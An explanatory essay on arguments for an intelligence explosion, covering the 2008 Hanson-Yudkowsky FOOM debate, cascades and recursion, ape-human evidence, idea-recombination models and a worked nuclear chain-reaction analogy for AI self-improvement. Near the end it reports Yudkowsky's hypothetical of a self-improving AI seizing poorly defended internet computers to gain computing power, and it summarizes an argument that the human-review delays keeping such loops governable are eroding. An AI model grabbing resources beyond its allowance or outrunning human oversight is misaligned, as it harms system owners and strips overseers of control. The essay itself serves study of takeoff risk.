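# Recursion, cascades and insight in arguments for an intelligence explosion

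## The 2008 debate and the mechanisms it separated

An intelligence explosion is a run of self-improvement in which each gain in machine intelligence brings the next gain sooner. The statistician I. J. Good (1965) named the idea and gave a short argument for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. A machine that could far outdo any human at every intellectual task could also design a better machine than people can, because designing machines is one of those tasks. The better machine could then do the same.

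In that form, the argument leaves open whether each turn of the loop would take an afternoon or a century, whether each would be harder than the last, and whether one laboratory or everybody would end up with the result. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated these questions in the last weeks of 2008.

### The debate

Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and had earlier worked for nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute. They shared a blog, *Overcoming Bias*, where they debated in a long series of posts beginning on 12 November, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller. They also held a live debate in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects these posts, the live debate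 and some earlier posts from June 2008.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that each help to improve the others. It plans to put them through repeated rounds of mutual improvement, keeping the main results to itself, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team had set out to use its own tools to build better ones and demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and displaced no one. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones. He asked why a self-improving AI should seem more plausible than UberTool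 if the UberTool plan sounds absurd.

In a summary on 18 November, Hanson listed what he and Yudkowsky agreed on: machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact, it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and somebody should be working on how to make it friendly. They differed modestly over how it would first be achieved, with Hanson expecting software copies of particular human brains and Yudkowsky expecting programmers to write an AI directly. Their large disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded system would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance at less than 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%, though Yudkowsky did not volunteer a figure himself.

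When Yudkowsky was slow to set out his argument, Hanson wrote a version for him. In that version, a machine can rewrite all of its own code, which people cannot do with their brains, and it grows faster as it gets smarter. A system that grows faster eventually wins, however far behind it starts. With a large enough advantage, one computer could therefore go within a few days from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

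Yudkowsky answered with a different picture, in which a labourer pushes a wheelbarrow at constant speed and a graph of distance against time is a straight line. If the barrow's speed is instead proportional to the distance it has already travelled, the line becomes an exponential. Evolution improved human brains, and human brains advanced science, but he thought that brains did little to change evolution and science did little to change brains. He thought that an AI improving its own design, by contrast, would change the system doing the improving. He expected the resulting curve to be flat below some threshold and explosive above it.

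He stated the claim most precisely on 1 December, when he said that AI development would probably at some point bring a fast, local rise in capability, taking weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The resulting system would be far cleverer than anything else around and could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. The debaters called this FOOM, an explosion that is both fast and confined to one project.

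### Three questions that run together

Hanson, like Yudkowsky, thought AI progress could be fast. He read history as a series of growth modes, each much faster than the one before, with the shifts at animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From the spacing of those shifts, he thought another might be due within a century. The shift would take a few years at most, and afterwards the economy would double every week to a month. Yudkowsky put the present doubling time at sixteen years, so this would be about 190 to 830 times faster than today's growth. Yudkowsky noted that most people who rejected his own scenario doubted that the change would be fast, whereas Hanson doubted that it would be local.

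So at least three questions are in play, and a yes to one does not carry the others with it.

Progress can accelerate without being sudden, as savings do at compound interest, where each year adds more than the last.

Does capability jump well above its earlier trend? A jump can happen without any later acceleration, as when a firm doubles its staff overnight and then carries on at the new pace.

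Hanson's historical cases differ on whether a gain stays with the project that made it. The form of life from which everything on Earth descends seems to have eliminated all trace of any other. Farming and industry also transformed growth, but with much less inequality between winners and losers. Hanson attributed this mainly to information, which by then spread much more easily to others.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were close on the first question. On the second, they disagreed about whether the change would take years or weeks. They could not resolve the third, as Hanson acknowledged when he concluded his side of the debate on 7 December. He could imagine the whole AI sector growing very quickly, but not one project getting far ahead of the others while developers shared standards and content.

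Yudkowsky offered his list of mechanisms as a list of sources of discontinuity, so it mostly addresses the second question. In his post of 1 December, after completing the list, he said he had not yet discussed localization, except to note that a first burst of self-improvement could not spread rapidly through human brains because nobody can rewrite them. Someone could therefore accept every mechanism on the list and still side with Hanson on localization.

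### Opportunities, resources, efficiency

Yudkowsky wanted a way to discuss the speed of progress that would cover evolution, human invention and AI. His basic concept is the optimizer, which is anything that searches for and selects improvements, such as natural selection or a human engineer. If a car's parts were put together at random, the result would almost certainly not travel, because only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements make a working car. An optimizer is a process that finds such rare arrangements.

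According to Yudkowsky, how fast an optimizer makes progress depends on three quantities. The first, which he called optimization slope, is the number and quality of the improvements near the search's current position. The second is the resources available for the search, such as computing power for a program or the number of individuals in a breeding population. The third is efficiency, which is how much searching the optimizer gets out of given resources and depends on how the optimizer itself is built.

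The history of life has an example of each. The cell mostly changed the slope, by making a rich new range of designs possible through specialization and division of labour. An adaptation that lets a species extract more food is a gain in resources, because it supports a larger population, in which any given mutation turns up sooner. Sexual reproduction changed how natural selection works by adding genetic recombination to the older cycle of mutation and reproduction. It is his standard example of a change to the optimizer itself, a kind of change he thought very rare.

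Yudkowsky claimed only loose, qualitative conclusions for the scheme. He might conclude from it that things ought to speed up at a certain point, but not that a doubling time would halve. He guessed that the speed of evolution rises with the logarithm of population size until the search has covered its whole neighbourhood, but added that he was eyeballing this rather than doing the mathematics. Hanson preferred the abstractions of growth economics because, he said, thousands of researchers had tested them over decades on other systems.

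### The list of mechanisms

On 24 November Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, set out three of his five sources of discontinuity. The remaining two followed the next day, when he called the list "somewhat ad-hoc", and on 1 December he added roughness and resource overhangs. In full:

- A cascade is a chain of different advances in which each makes the next one reachable. Someone learns to drive, can therefore take a job across town, and pays for an evening course out of the wages.
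- A cycle is a repeatable process whose output becomes its own input, like savings whose interest stays in the account.
- An insight is a piece of knowledge that lowers the cost of a wide range of problems at once. A child who understands column addition can stop memorizing sums.
- Recursion is a cycle that runs through the optimizer's own thinking machinery, so that the improver gets improved. Everyday life has no clean example. A student who works out a better way to study comes near it, but the brain doing the studying stays as it was.
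- "Magic" was Yudkowsky's word for unforeseeable capabilities, feats that a less able mind could not have predicted. A dog has no way to guess that a phone call will end at the vet's.
- Roughness is unevenness in the search space, so that the same steady effort brings quick progress in one stretch and slow progress in another. The edge of a jigsaw goes together in minutes and the sky takes all evening.
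- An overhang is a stock of unused resources that becomes usable all at once, as when an heir turns twenty-one and the whole trust fund opens that morning.

These seven forces are not independent. For example, Yudkowsky described cycles as very regular cascades. Several of the others are easiest to sort by which of his three quantities they change. Cascades and roughness affect the slope, an overhang affects resources, and insight and recursion affect efficiency. Roughness can slow progress as well as speed it up, since a search can move from easy ground to hard ground or the reverse, and nothing in its definition favours an explosion.

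Most of the list is familiar from human history, which has many examples of cascades, reinvestment and good ideas. Hanson could accept all that without alarm. He wrote that dozens of relevant factors usually develop together, and that growth in some speeds growth in others through several loops, yet the result is still steady exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. He thought a FOOM would require a loop much stronger than everything that damps it. Yudkowsky thought recursion was the one item on the list that human history lacked, and he next tried to say exactly where it differs.

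### Five levels

A great deal of optimization happens before anyone designs a bridge. Yudkowsky sorted this optimization into five levels, with boundaries he called semi-arbitrary. He illustrated them with a person designing a bridge and an AI, more sophisticated than any that existed in 2008, assigned to write a chess program.

| Level | A person designs a bridge | An AI writes a chess program |
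|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive: what builds the mind | Natural selection | The human programmers who wrote the AI |
| Cognitive: the mind's own algorithms | Neural circuitry, mostly hidden from its owner | The AI's algorithms |
| Metaknowledge: knowledge of how to think | Science, mathematics | How to go about a programming problem |
| Knowledge | How gravity works | Chess and search trees |
| Object level: the particular task | The bridge | The chess program |

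In both columns, each level affects only the levels below it. The finished bridge doesn't change the engineer's neurons, and the chess program doesn't change the AI's algorithms. But suppose the AI's task is to find a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. The AI stores its own memories with an algorithm of this sort, so it can install any improvement it finds. This moves its work from the bottom row to the top, where it does the job its programmers used to do.

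Yudkowsky therefore objected to describing farming or science as humanity's own recursive self-improvement. Farming fed more thinkers and science gave them better procedures, but neither changed the cognitive level. He also believed that people badly underrate this level, because introspection shows them their knowledge but not the machinery that uses it. He suggested that people have to look at a chimpanzee to see that machinery vary.

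Hanson had already tested an earlier version of the scheme, from June 2008, against the historical record. He took Yudkowsky to rank new kinds of optimizer as the most important innovations, followed by changes to the way existing ones work (cells, sex, writing, science), and then everything else. If so, the largest increases in growth should line up with the highest-ranking changes, but Hanson did not find that they do. Humans, farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates by similar proportions. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and what they wrote did little to help grow crops. Scientific thinking had appeared at many times and places before industry. He added that being able to change one's own design does not bring the wisdom to change it usefully.

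Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into him, and that population and output are poor measures of how fast designs improve. For example, a new breed of wolf might burn 10% more energy a day and hunt 20% better. It would replace the old breed, but the same supply of prey would then support fewer wolves. The point about wolves is fair, but if growth rates cannot test the theory, something else has to. Hanson said that without such data he could not see where Yudkowsky's confidence came from.

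Hanson also asked why changes at the upper levels should cause a future speedup if they had not caused the past ones. Yudkowsky answered that the future contains a feedback loop that the past does not. The only past evidence he still relied on was the evolution of the human brain, which he took as evidence that better minds had not become steadily harder to find.

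## Cascades: one advance makes others reachable

Each advance in a cascade changes what the search can reach next, so progress can speed up even if the optimizer works no harder and thinks no better than before. A burst of progress is therefore not by itself a sign that the optimizer has improved.

Suppose a workshop tests ten designs a year and one design in a hundred is an improvement, so it finds one improvement every ten years. Then it invents a reliable small motor, which makes possible a family of machines in which one design in five is an improvement. The workshop still tests ten designs a year, but it now finds two improvements a year, twenty times its old rate. Once it has built the good machines in that family, its rate falls back to one improvement a decade unless one of them has made another family possible. Someone who saw only a dated list of its inventions might well conclude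 that it had hired better engineers for a while.

Yudkowsky interpreted most of the history of life this way. In posts he exchanged with Hanson in November 2008, he argued that changes to the optimizer itself are rare, so most of the unevenness in the record must come from innovations that made others possible. DNA, for example, separated storing a pattern from having a chemically useful shape. Nerve cells may have made large moving animals possible by letting one side of the body signal to the other. He added that such progress can accelerate exponentially if each new gene or piece of knowledge brings more opportunities for improvement. Hanson agreed that the amount of new search space an innovation opens up helps predict how much it will matter.

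### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky's main example is the human brain. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genetic material and their lines split only a few million years ago, yet their abilities differ greatly. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he guessed at how this happened. An ape that models the minds of others gets better at modelling its own. That supports nested thoughts, which make language possible. Language leads to politics, which favors those who can outwit their rivals, and eventually wit becomes attractive in a mate. He didn't insist on these steps or their order, which are hard to tell from fossils, but he claimed that a series of improvements separates the two species and that it never started in chimpanzees.

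He also said that natural selection did not speed up during these advances. That is hard to maintain strictly, because in his own chain politics increased the pressure to outwit others. In a later comment he accepted that selection on brain-related genes had been stronger in the human line, though nowhere near a thousand times stronger. The human case is therefore only roughly a cascade under constant search effort, since some of the advances changed what selection favoured.

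Yudkowsky used the same comparison to argue that better minds had not become steadily harder to find. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, not a thousand times, and most of the architecture seems to be the same. Successive equal steps towards human intelligence also did not seem to take exponentially longer. Hanson replied that a factor of four fell far short of showing that natural selection escapes diminishing returns. He asked whether anyone had published such a result, and thought a journal would want more analysis than Yudkowsky had given.

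Hanson's doubt seems right to me as far as measurement goes, because nobody has a unit for what the extra brain tissue added. One could credit it with spaceflight, but much of that credit belongs to thousands of years of accumulated culture. The comparison is evidence against a large barrier between ape and human intelligence, because evolution, a slow and blind process, got from one to the other in a few million years. It doesn't show how hard it would be to go further.

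### What evolution was selecting for

*Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replies to the ape-human argument, and Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes the reply at length. Christiano argued that chimpanzee evolution was mostly not selecting for the abilities that set humans apart, such as making technology, doing science and accumulating culture. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at these things, but there was little selection pressure for them. Natural selection doesn't favor traits because they will help distant descendants. It also acts on individuals, who gain little from passing on their knowledge even when the group gains enormously.

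On this account, progress is steady on whatever measure a process selects for, but can jump on other measures. If engineers make engines a little lighter every year, there is still a single year in which engines first become light enough to lift an aeroplane. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful, so Christiano expected usefulness to rise fairly steadily.

In an online conversation with Christiano about the essay, Yudkowsky granted that the path to general ability should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for it, but he thought the human case still offered evidence about which designs are possible (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Selection for chipping flint axes and outwitting other humans produced a brain that could later build a nuclear plant. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so he argued that a fairly small change to a brain built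 for ape problems must have enabled it to solve a vast range of new ones. AI developers could find a similar change, whatever evolution was selecting for.

Yudkowsky also objected to assuming that progress will be smooth by default once evolution is no longer driving it, because a smooth curve is a specific prediction that needs its own support. He argued that an earlier design with 95% of the technology may not have even 10% of the effect, and gave the example that chimpanzees do not have spaceships that get a tenth of the way to the Moon.

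This answer shows that a jump is possible, but it doesn't rule out Christiano's expectation that developers would build many weaker but useful designs before reaching such a design.

Ngo thought chimpanzees had fairly good general cognitive and social skills but seriously lacked cultural ones: language, imitation and teaching. He gave a 45% probability to Christiano's explanation, that evolution does not select directly for cultural skills in such animals, 40% to these skills being of little use until a species has other abilities, and 15% to their being too complex to acquire without those abilities. Either of the last two explanations would favour a sudden jump.

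To support the 40%, Ngo cited work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals copy one another. If each attempt to copy a skill succeeds with probability *p*, the skill lasts on average for 1/(1 − *p*) attempts, counting the one that fails. At 90% accuracy that is ten attempts, at 95% it is twenty, and at 99% it is a hundred. As copying becomes more accurate, each further small improvement therefore makes a skill last longer by a larger amount. This could happen even if selection favoured culture all along, so it is a problem for Christiano's link between steady selection and steady progress.

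Christiano's reply also requires that AI developers do not overlook simple, powerful changes for long. A commenter on Ngo's post noted that some simple changes must have made apes better at culture, since humans did evolve. Ngo put the probability that humans would continually pursue all the equivalent changes to AI at only 30%. AI researchers had, for example, dismissed neural networks after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons*. Ngo added that developers leave most of the design of a modern system to an automatic training process. They understand its results poorly and may not be able to direct them towards the ability they want. Even so, he called Christiano's argument plausible, though far from fully convincing, and moved only a little towards expecting very fast progress.

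In April 2023 Quintin Pope rejected the comparison with evolution altogether in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in how widely an AI's abilities generalize. An animal starts learning almost from scratch and learns over billions of small steps before it dies, while evolution takes a single step per generation. What the animal learned is lost when it dies, as Yudkowsky had noted of cats in June 2008. Pope argued that a process like this was bound to produce a jump once each generation could build on what the previous one had learned, as humans did through culture. Developers do not train AI this way, so he thought human evolution was a very bad basis for predicting what AI training will do.

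If Pope is right about the main cause, the jump came from a one-time change in how learning accumulates, and an AI trained on human writing already benefits from that change. There would then be much less reason to expect another such jump. This would not affect Yudkowsky's narrower point that a fairly small change in brain design was enough to make human culture possible.

### Farming, writing and growth modes

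Yudkowsky's other example is farming, which began when the brain was no longer changing much. Farming allowed perhaps a hundred times as many people to live in some areas. He doubted that they did a hundred times as much lasting thinking, since many were badly fed and they had no writing to preserve their ideas. He was more interested in what farming led to. Farmers stay in one place and repeat the same work, so they trade regularly. Regular trade led to records of debts, which led to writing.

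Farming also produced surplus crops. Tax collectors took them, which supported the growth of governments, cities and specialized professions. Yudkowsky suspected that accumulated thought on a subject gained more from one person spending a lifetime on it than from having a hundred farmers ponder it now and then instead of one hunter-gatherer.

In Hanson's series of growth modes, farming marks one of the sudden drops in the economy's doubling time. He said growth rates rose about a hundredfold with it. A rise of that size would shorten a doubling time of 100,000 years to 1,000.

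Hanson wanted a cause that fitted the timing of the jump to farming. He dismissed writing as the main cause and found specialized work more promising, though still hard to establish. He guessed that people had slowly learned enough about managing plants and animals to live off the land near one place instead of wandering. For the jump to industry, he pointed to networks of specialists, which could not form until the economy was large and dense enough.

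Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agree on the order of events, since both put farming before writing. Hanson's explanation of farming also looks like a cascade, in which many small advances eventually bring a large one within reach. But they drew different lessons from it. Because three sudden jumps account for most of the acceleration in human history, Hanson expected another jump rather than continuous acceleration.

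Hanson's examples of advances that help others without setting off an explosion include cheaper transport, which lets industries serve larger regions, and tougher equipment, which lets people farm or mine in more places. He added that few nations or species ever grow a thousandfold or keep accelerating for long. Yudkowsky's earlier objection to growth rates as a measure also applies here. But Hanson was generalizing from three jumps and Yudkowsky from one cascade among apes, and neither is much of a basis for a forecast.

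### Ideas made from other ideas

Yudkowsky complained in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that economists do not ask where discoveries come from. Hanson referred him to Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998), which presents an economic model in which new ideas come from combining old ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones.

Yudkowsky's account of this literature has ideas combining three at a time. The number of different triples that *N* ideas allow is

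*N*(*N* − 1)(*N* − 2) / 6.

Ten ideas can be combined into 120 different groups of three, twenty into 1,140 and forty into 9,880. Going from ten ideas to forty therefore gives about 82 times as many combinations to try.

Suppose that researchers can work through a hundred triples a year. With ten ideas, they would finish in a little over a year. With forty, they would need about a century, and each success would add a new idea and hundreds of new triples. The backlog would soon grow far faster than they could clear it. Adding researchers would then speed up progress much more than adding ideas, which would make almost no difference. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by the supply of potential ideas than by people's ability to make them usable.

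Yudkowsky withdrew his complaint, read some of the literature and returned on 4 December with a different objection. He argued that the growth models use only one consequence of the mathematics, that there are more ideas than people to exploit them. Any other theory with that consequence would fit the same economic data, whether ideas combine in pairs, in threes or not at all, so a good fit does not confirm the formula for triples. He added that anyone who tried to build an AI on this account of invention would soon find it useless.

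Yudkowsky also doubted that good ideas were so plentiful, and said his friends in venture capital would laugh at the notion. A distribution with many poor ideas and a few excellent ones seemed more realistic to him. Hanson asked whether one unrealistic model was supposed to make the whole field useless, or to make Yudkowsky's own abstractions just as good.

I think Yudkowsky was right about the formula, but his objection also applies to his own historical account. The sequence he gives, from modelling other minds to sexual selection on wit, is one of many that would fit the same fossils. He himself said that people who criticize others' abstractions should ask how far the data constrain their own.

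*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) addressed his point about quality by treating each combination of ingredients as a random draw from a distribution of good and bad ideas. An earlier model by Kortum treated single ideas this way, but relied on a Pareto distribution, in which outstanding ideas are fairly common. Jones found that this assumption is unnecessary with combinations, because the number of draws can grow quickly enough to make up for even a very rapid fall in the chance of a better idea.

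If the quality of recipes follows an exponential distribution, the best of *n* recipes improves only with the logarithm of *n*. But *N* ingredients allow 2<sup>*N*</sup> recipes, so the best recipe improves roughly in proportion to *N*. Twenty ingredients give about a million recipes and forty give about a trillion, and the best of the trillion is about twice as good as the best of the million. This assumes that every recipe is tried, but Weitzman argued that people cannot try recipes as fast as new ones become possible.

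### Where a cascade stops

How far a cascade runs depends on which further advances happen to be within reach, and Yudkowsky thought it very difficult to predict which advances would start one. If each advance makes fewer than one further advance reachable on average (a multiplication factor below one, as the next section calls it), the cascade eventually stops, though many advances may come first. If ideas never run short, as in Weitzman's model, progress can continue, but only as fast as researchers can test new ideas.

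Whatever series of changes produced the human brain, it had slowed or stopped by the time of the first farmers, who had the same main brain regions as people today. Growth sped up again because farming fed more people and freed some of them to specialize. A cascade adds to the search effort only if one of its advances happens to do so, as farming did.

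## Cycles and the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction

A cycle feeds its output back in as input and repeats the same kind of step each time. The steps of a cascade are less regular. Farming led to writing, for example, but it cannot do so again in a society that already writes. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky illustrated a cycle with someone who turns a potato and an hour's work into a potato clock, sells it for two potatoes and starts again. The potatoes gained in each round can be counted, so the cycle has a measurable rate. A small change in that rate can determine whether the process dies out or keeps growing.

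The comparison between thought and a nuclear chain reaction is much older than the 2008 debate. Turing (1950) used it when answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. He allowed that an idea put into a machine might produce a brief response and then nothing more, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He also compared the idea to a neutron that enters an atomic pile (an early name for a reactor) too small to sustain a reaction and causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance would very likely grow until it destroyed the pile.

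Turing thought that most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A fairly small proportion were supercritical and might build a whole theory from a single idea. Animal minds seemed to him clearly subcritical. He then asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, and admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument. His version does not require the machine to redesign itself, since a mathematician who gets three new ideas from every idea she hears is supercritical in his sense without redesigning her brain.

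### Fermi's pile

Yudkowsky based his version of the comparison on the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape from the pile, and some strike other uranium atoms and split them. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. The pile is subcritical if *k* is below one, critical if it equals one and supercritical if it is above one.

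Fermi calculated that *k* would reach one between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December 1942, with 57 layers in place, his team began to withdraw the last control rod, a strip of wood covered in neutron-absorbing cadmium. After each small step the radiation rose and then levelled off, the first time at a point Fermi had marked in advance on the graph. At 11:30 a.m. an emergency rod dropped in and shut down the pile, so Fermi sent everyone to lunch. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the control rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the radiation would not level off.

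Fermi let the reaction run for 28 minutes at a *k* of 1.0006, with the intensity doubling every two minutes. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the total increase at around 16,000-fold, which matches fourteen doublings.

Yudkowsky argued that a pile with 57 layers looks very much like one with 56 but behaves very differently, because there is a huge difference between a *k* of 0.9994 and a *k* of 1.0006. He suggested that self-improving AI might have a similar threshold. The comparison is therefore about a single pile going quickly from nearly inert to extremely reactive. As the research group AI Impacts explains in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, it does not concern how much more powerful atomic bombs were than earlier explosives.

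### Why the pile took two minutes to double

At a *k* of 1.0006, each generation of fissions is only 0.06% larger than the one before. The number of generations *n* needed for a doubling satisfies 1.0006<sup>*n*</sup> = 2, so

*n* = ln 2 / ln 1.0006 ≈ 1,156.

If 1,156 generations took two minutes, each one took about a tenth of a second.

In a graphite pile, the average time between generations of neutrons is a little under a tenth of a second, and a small fraction of the neutrons account for nearly all of it. Most neutrons come out at the instant of fission, and these "prompt" neutrons cause the next fission within about a thousandth of a second. But about 0.65% come from the later decay of the fission products, after an average delay of roughly 13 seconds. Averaged over all the neutrons, that delay is 0.0065 × 13 seconds, or about 0.08 seconds.

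Fermi's pile could not have sustained its reaction without delayed neutrons. Its multiplication factor, *k*, was about 1.0006, but counting only the prompt neutrons it was about 1.0006 × 0.9935 = 0.994, which is subcritical. Because the reaction depended on delayed neutrons, it grew slowly enough for people to control it by moving a rod. A reaction reaches prompt criticality when *k* is about 0.65% above one. The prompt neutrons can then sustain it by themselves, and the delays no longer limit how fast it grows.

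Yudkowsky gives a tenth of a second as the doubling time of a prompt-critical mass. If the prompt neutrons alone multiply by 1.0006 per generation, each generation would last about 0.00009 seconds, which is reasonable for a reactor that slows its neutrons with water. In Fermi's graphite pile, doubling would have taken about a second. In a bomb, where a generation lasts around a hundred-millionth of a second and *k* is well above one, doubling takes far less than a millionth of a second. Yudkowsky's figure therefore doesn't apply to every prompt-critical mass, though he was right that the reaction becomes enormously faster.

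The value of *k* alone therefore does not determine how fast something grows. One reader of the debate was puzzled that money in the bank, which might multiply by 1.02, seemed to have a higher *k* than a pile of uranium. But each generation of savings takes a year, so the money takes 35 years to double.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the same idea to AI, where "generation time" is the time to go once around the feedback loop. This could be seconds for an AI redesigning the software around a fixed model, months for developing better training methods and decades for developing a new way of making chips. Generation time differs from doubling time, which also depends on how much each round achieves. For example, a loop that doubles its input in one second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two seconds.

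The difference matters for the most extreme forecasts. In a model by Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on the chips that they improve. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, so capability cannot become infinite within it, however much each round adds. Once rounds reached that minimum time, a loop that multiplied capability by a fixed factor each round would grow exponentially, perhaps very fast, until something else stopped it, such as the limits of the hardware or the training data.

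Delays also affect whether people can keep control. Pesce (2026), in *Delayed Neutrons*, argues that AI's improvement of AI, like a reactor, stays governable because certain delays keep it slow enough for human institutions to act, and that these delays are eroding. By analogy with reactor physics, slow steps such as human review or data centre construction would set the pace only while the loop depends on them. If the fast steps had a *k* above one by themselves, the loop could run at their speed.

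### Amplification below the threshold

A subcritical loop can still have a large effect. Suppose researchers make one improvement to an AI, which leads to *k* further improvements on average. Each of those leads to *k* more, and so on. The total is

*S* = 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

Multiplying every term by *k* gives the same series without its first term, so *kS* = *S* − 1. Therefore, if *k* is below one,

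*S* = 1 / (1 − *k*).

The table gives this total for four values of *k*, along with the number of terms needed to reach at least half of it.

| *k* | Total improvements from one outside improvement | Terms needed to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 |

At a *k* of 0.2, the loop adds only a quarter to the improvements people make themselves. An optimizing compiler that speeds up its own code once and then finds nothing more to improve is a weak loop like this. At 0.9, if people make ten improvements a year, the total rises to a hundred, with the AI supplying the other ninety. Progress would still stop soon after people stopped making improvements.

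The formula also explains why Fermi's trace levelled off. Some uranium atoms split without being hit, which gives the pile a steady trickle of neutrons. A subcritical pile amplifies that trickle by 1/(1 − *k*). Each time the rod came further out, *k* rose and the radiation settled at a higher level. At a *k* of 0.9994, it would have settled at about 1,667 times the trickle.

Suppose one pile has a *k* of 0.9994 and another has a *k* of 1.0006. Both start with the same trickle of neutrons, and each generation takes about a tenth of a second. For the first few seconds their readings are almost identical. After two minutes, the second pile is only about twice as active as the first. After 28 minutes it is about 16,000 times as active, because the first has levelled off while the second is still growing. The eventual outcome changes abruptly at the threshold, but the difference between the piles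 takes time to appear, and it takes longer when generations are longer.

### Does a weaker loop come first?

Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff rests partly on continuity. In *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that before anybody builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will find out how to build a slightly worse version, which would already transform the world. He applied the same argument to self-improvement, expecting AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it.

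The formula partly supports him. If *k* rises smoothly from zero, developers will see their progress double by the time *k* reaches 0.5 and grow to ten times its original level by 0.9, before the loop can sustain itself. They should easily notice that they are approaching the threshold.

Yudkowsky answered in their 2021 conversation that "before" might mean five days rather than five years. There had been a nearly critical pile about an hour before the first critical one. Humans took some 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental systems to being barely able to build AI, which he considered a very short time on the timescale of evolution. He therefore expected AI that was mediocre at self-improvement to precede AI that was great at it by perhaps a month, or even an hour. He also pointed out that a pile behaves very differently at a multiplication factor of 0.999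 than at 1.001.

So they disagree about how quickly *k* would cross the last stretch, and a formula for a fixed *k* cannot settle that. Suppose researchers without help from the loop would raise *k* by 0.01 a month. At that pace, *k* takes ten months to go from 0.9 to 1. But improvements made by the loop could raise *k* too, and it would then rise 1/(1 − *k*) times as fast. Starting from zero, *k* would reach 0.5 after 37.5 months, 0.9 after 49.5 and 1 after 50.

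In this example, Christiano and Yudkowsky are both partly right. For a full year, research goes between two and ten times as fast as people could manage alone, which is Christiano's weaker loop. The last stretch then takes two weeks, much as Yudkowsky expected. But the calculation assumes that the loop's improvements arrive at once. At a *k* of 0.9, it takes seven terms of the series to get half of them, so the last stretch could be that short only if each round took a couple of days or less.

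Christiano expected rounds to be slow at first. He imagined AI making the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then doubling its speed again after perhaps six months, and again after three. When AI overtook human researchers, it would be about as fast as they were, so he thought its impact would then take about a year to double, rather than weeks. He reasoned that if one system could cause an intelligence explosion in a day, an earlier one could have caused it in a month, years before. In a 2022 exchange he went further, saying that *k* would be above one well before any takeoff. Progress would still be slow compared with human research then, so people could forecast the takeoff from existing trends.

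On that view, crossing the threshold would not be a major event, because each generation would take so long. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress well enough to make that comparison. He asked exactly when in prehistory human intelligence had been as fast as evolution. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls. Yudkowsky replied that this would be worth measuring but was not obviously relevant to anything important.

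Yudkowsky also thought that a weaker loop might exist with little effect. Developers might try an AI on a few small projects, then use the next version to improve itself, get excited and give it ten times the computing power. Christiano agreed that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing.

### Computing power as a way across

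Christiano's exception involves an overhang, since the unused resource is AI that could already be speeding up research. Yudkowsky had described another overhang in a post of 2 December 2008. In his example, an AI running on a thousand processors is improving itself so slowly that it would need another fifty years to make the changes it has already planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. It could also rent more computing power legally, for example by using half of the rented capacity to run a service in such demand that the income pays for all of it.

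More computing power does little to help a bad enough algorithm. For an AI somewhere between a brute-force chess program and a human player, Yudkowsky guessed that ten thousand times the computing power might speed up improvement only tenfold, which would still cut the fifty years of work to five.

But a faster loop does not necessarily have a higher *k*. A loop that was going to stop after five improvements could still stop after five, and just get there ten times sooner. For the AI to cross the threshold, each improvement must lead to more improvements than before. Yudkowsky thought this would happen because every later change to the AI's code would take effect on ten thousand times as much hardware. He compared it to adding uranium to a pile. The neutrons behave as before, but each has more uranium to travel through, so it is more likely to cause another fission.

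For example, suppose each improvement makes ten others possible, and the AI's original hardware lets it find 8% of them. Then *k* is 0.8, and one outside improvement leads to five in all. If the additional hardware lets it find 12%, *k* rises past the threshold to 1.2 without any new idea about intelligence, and the number of improvements grows from one round to the next.

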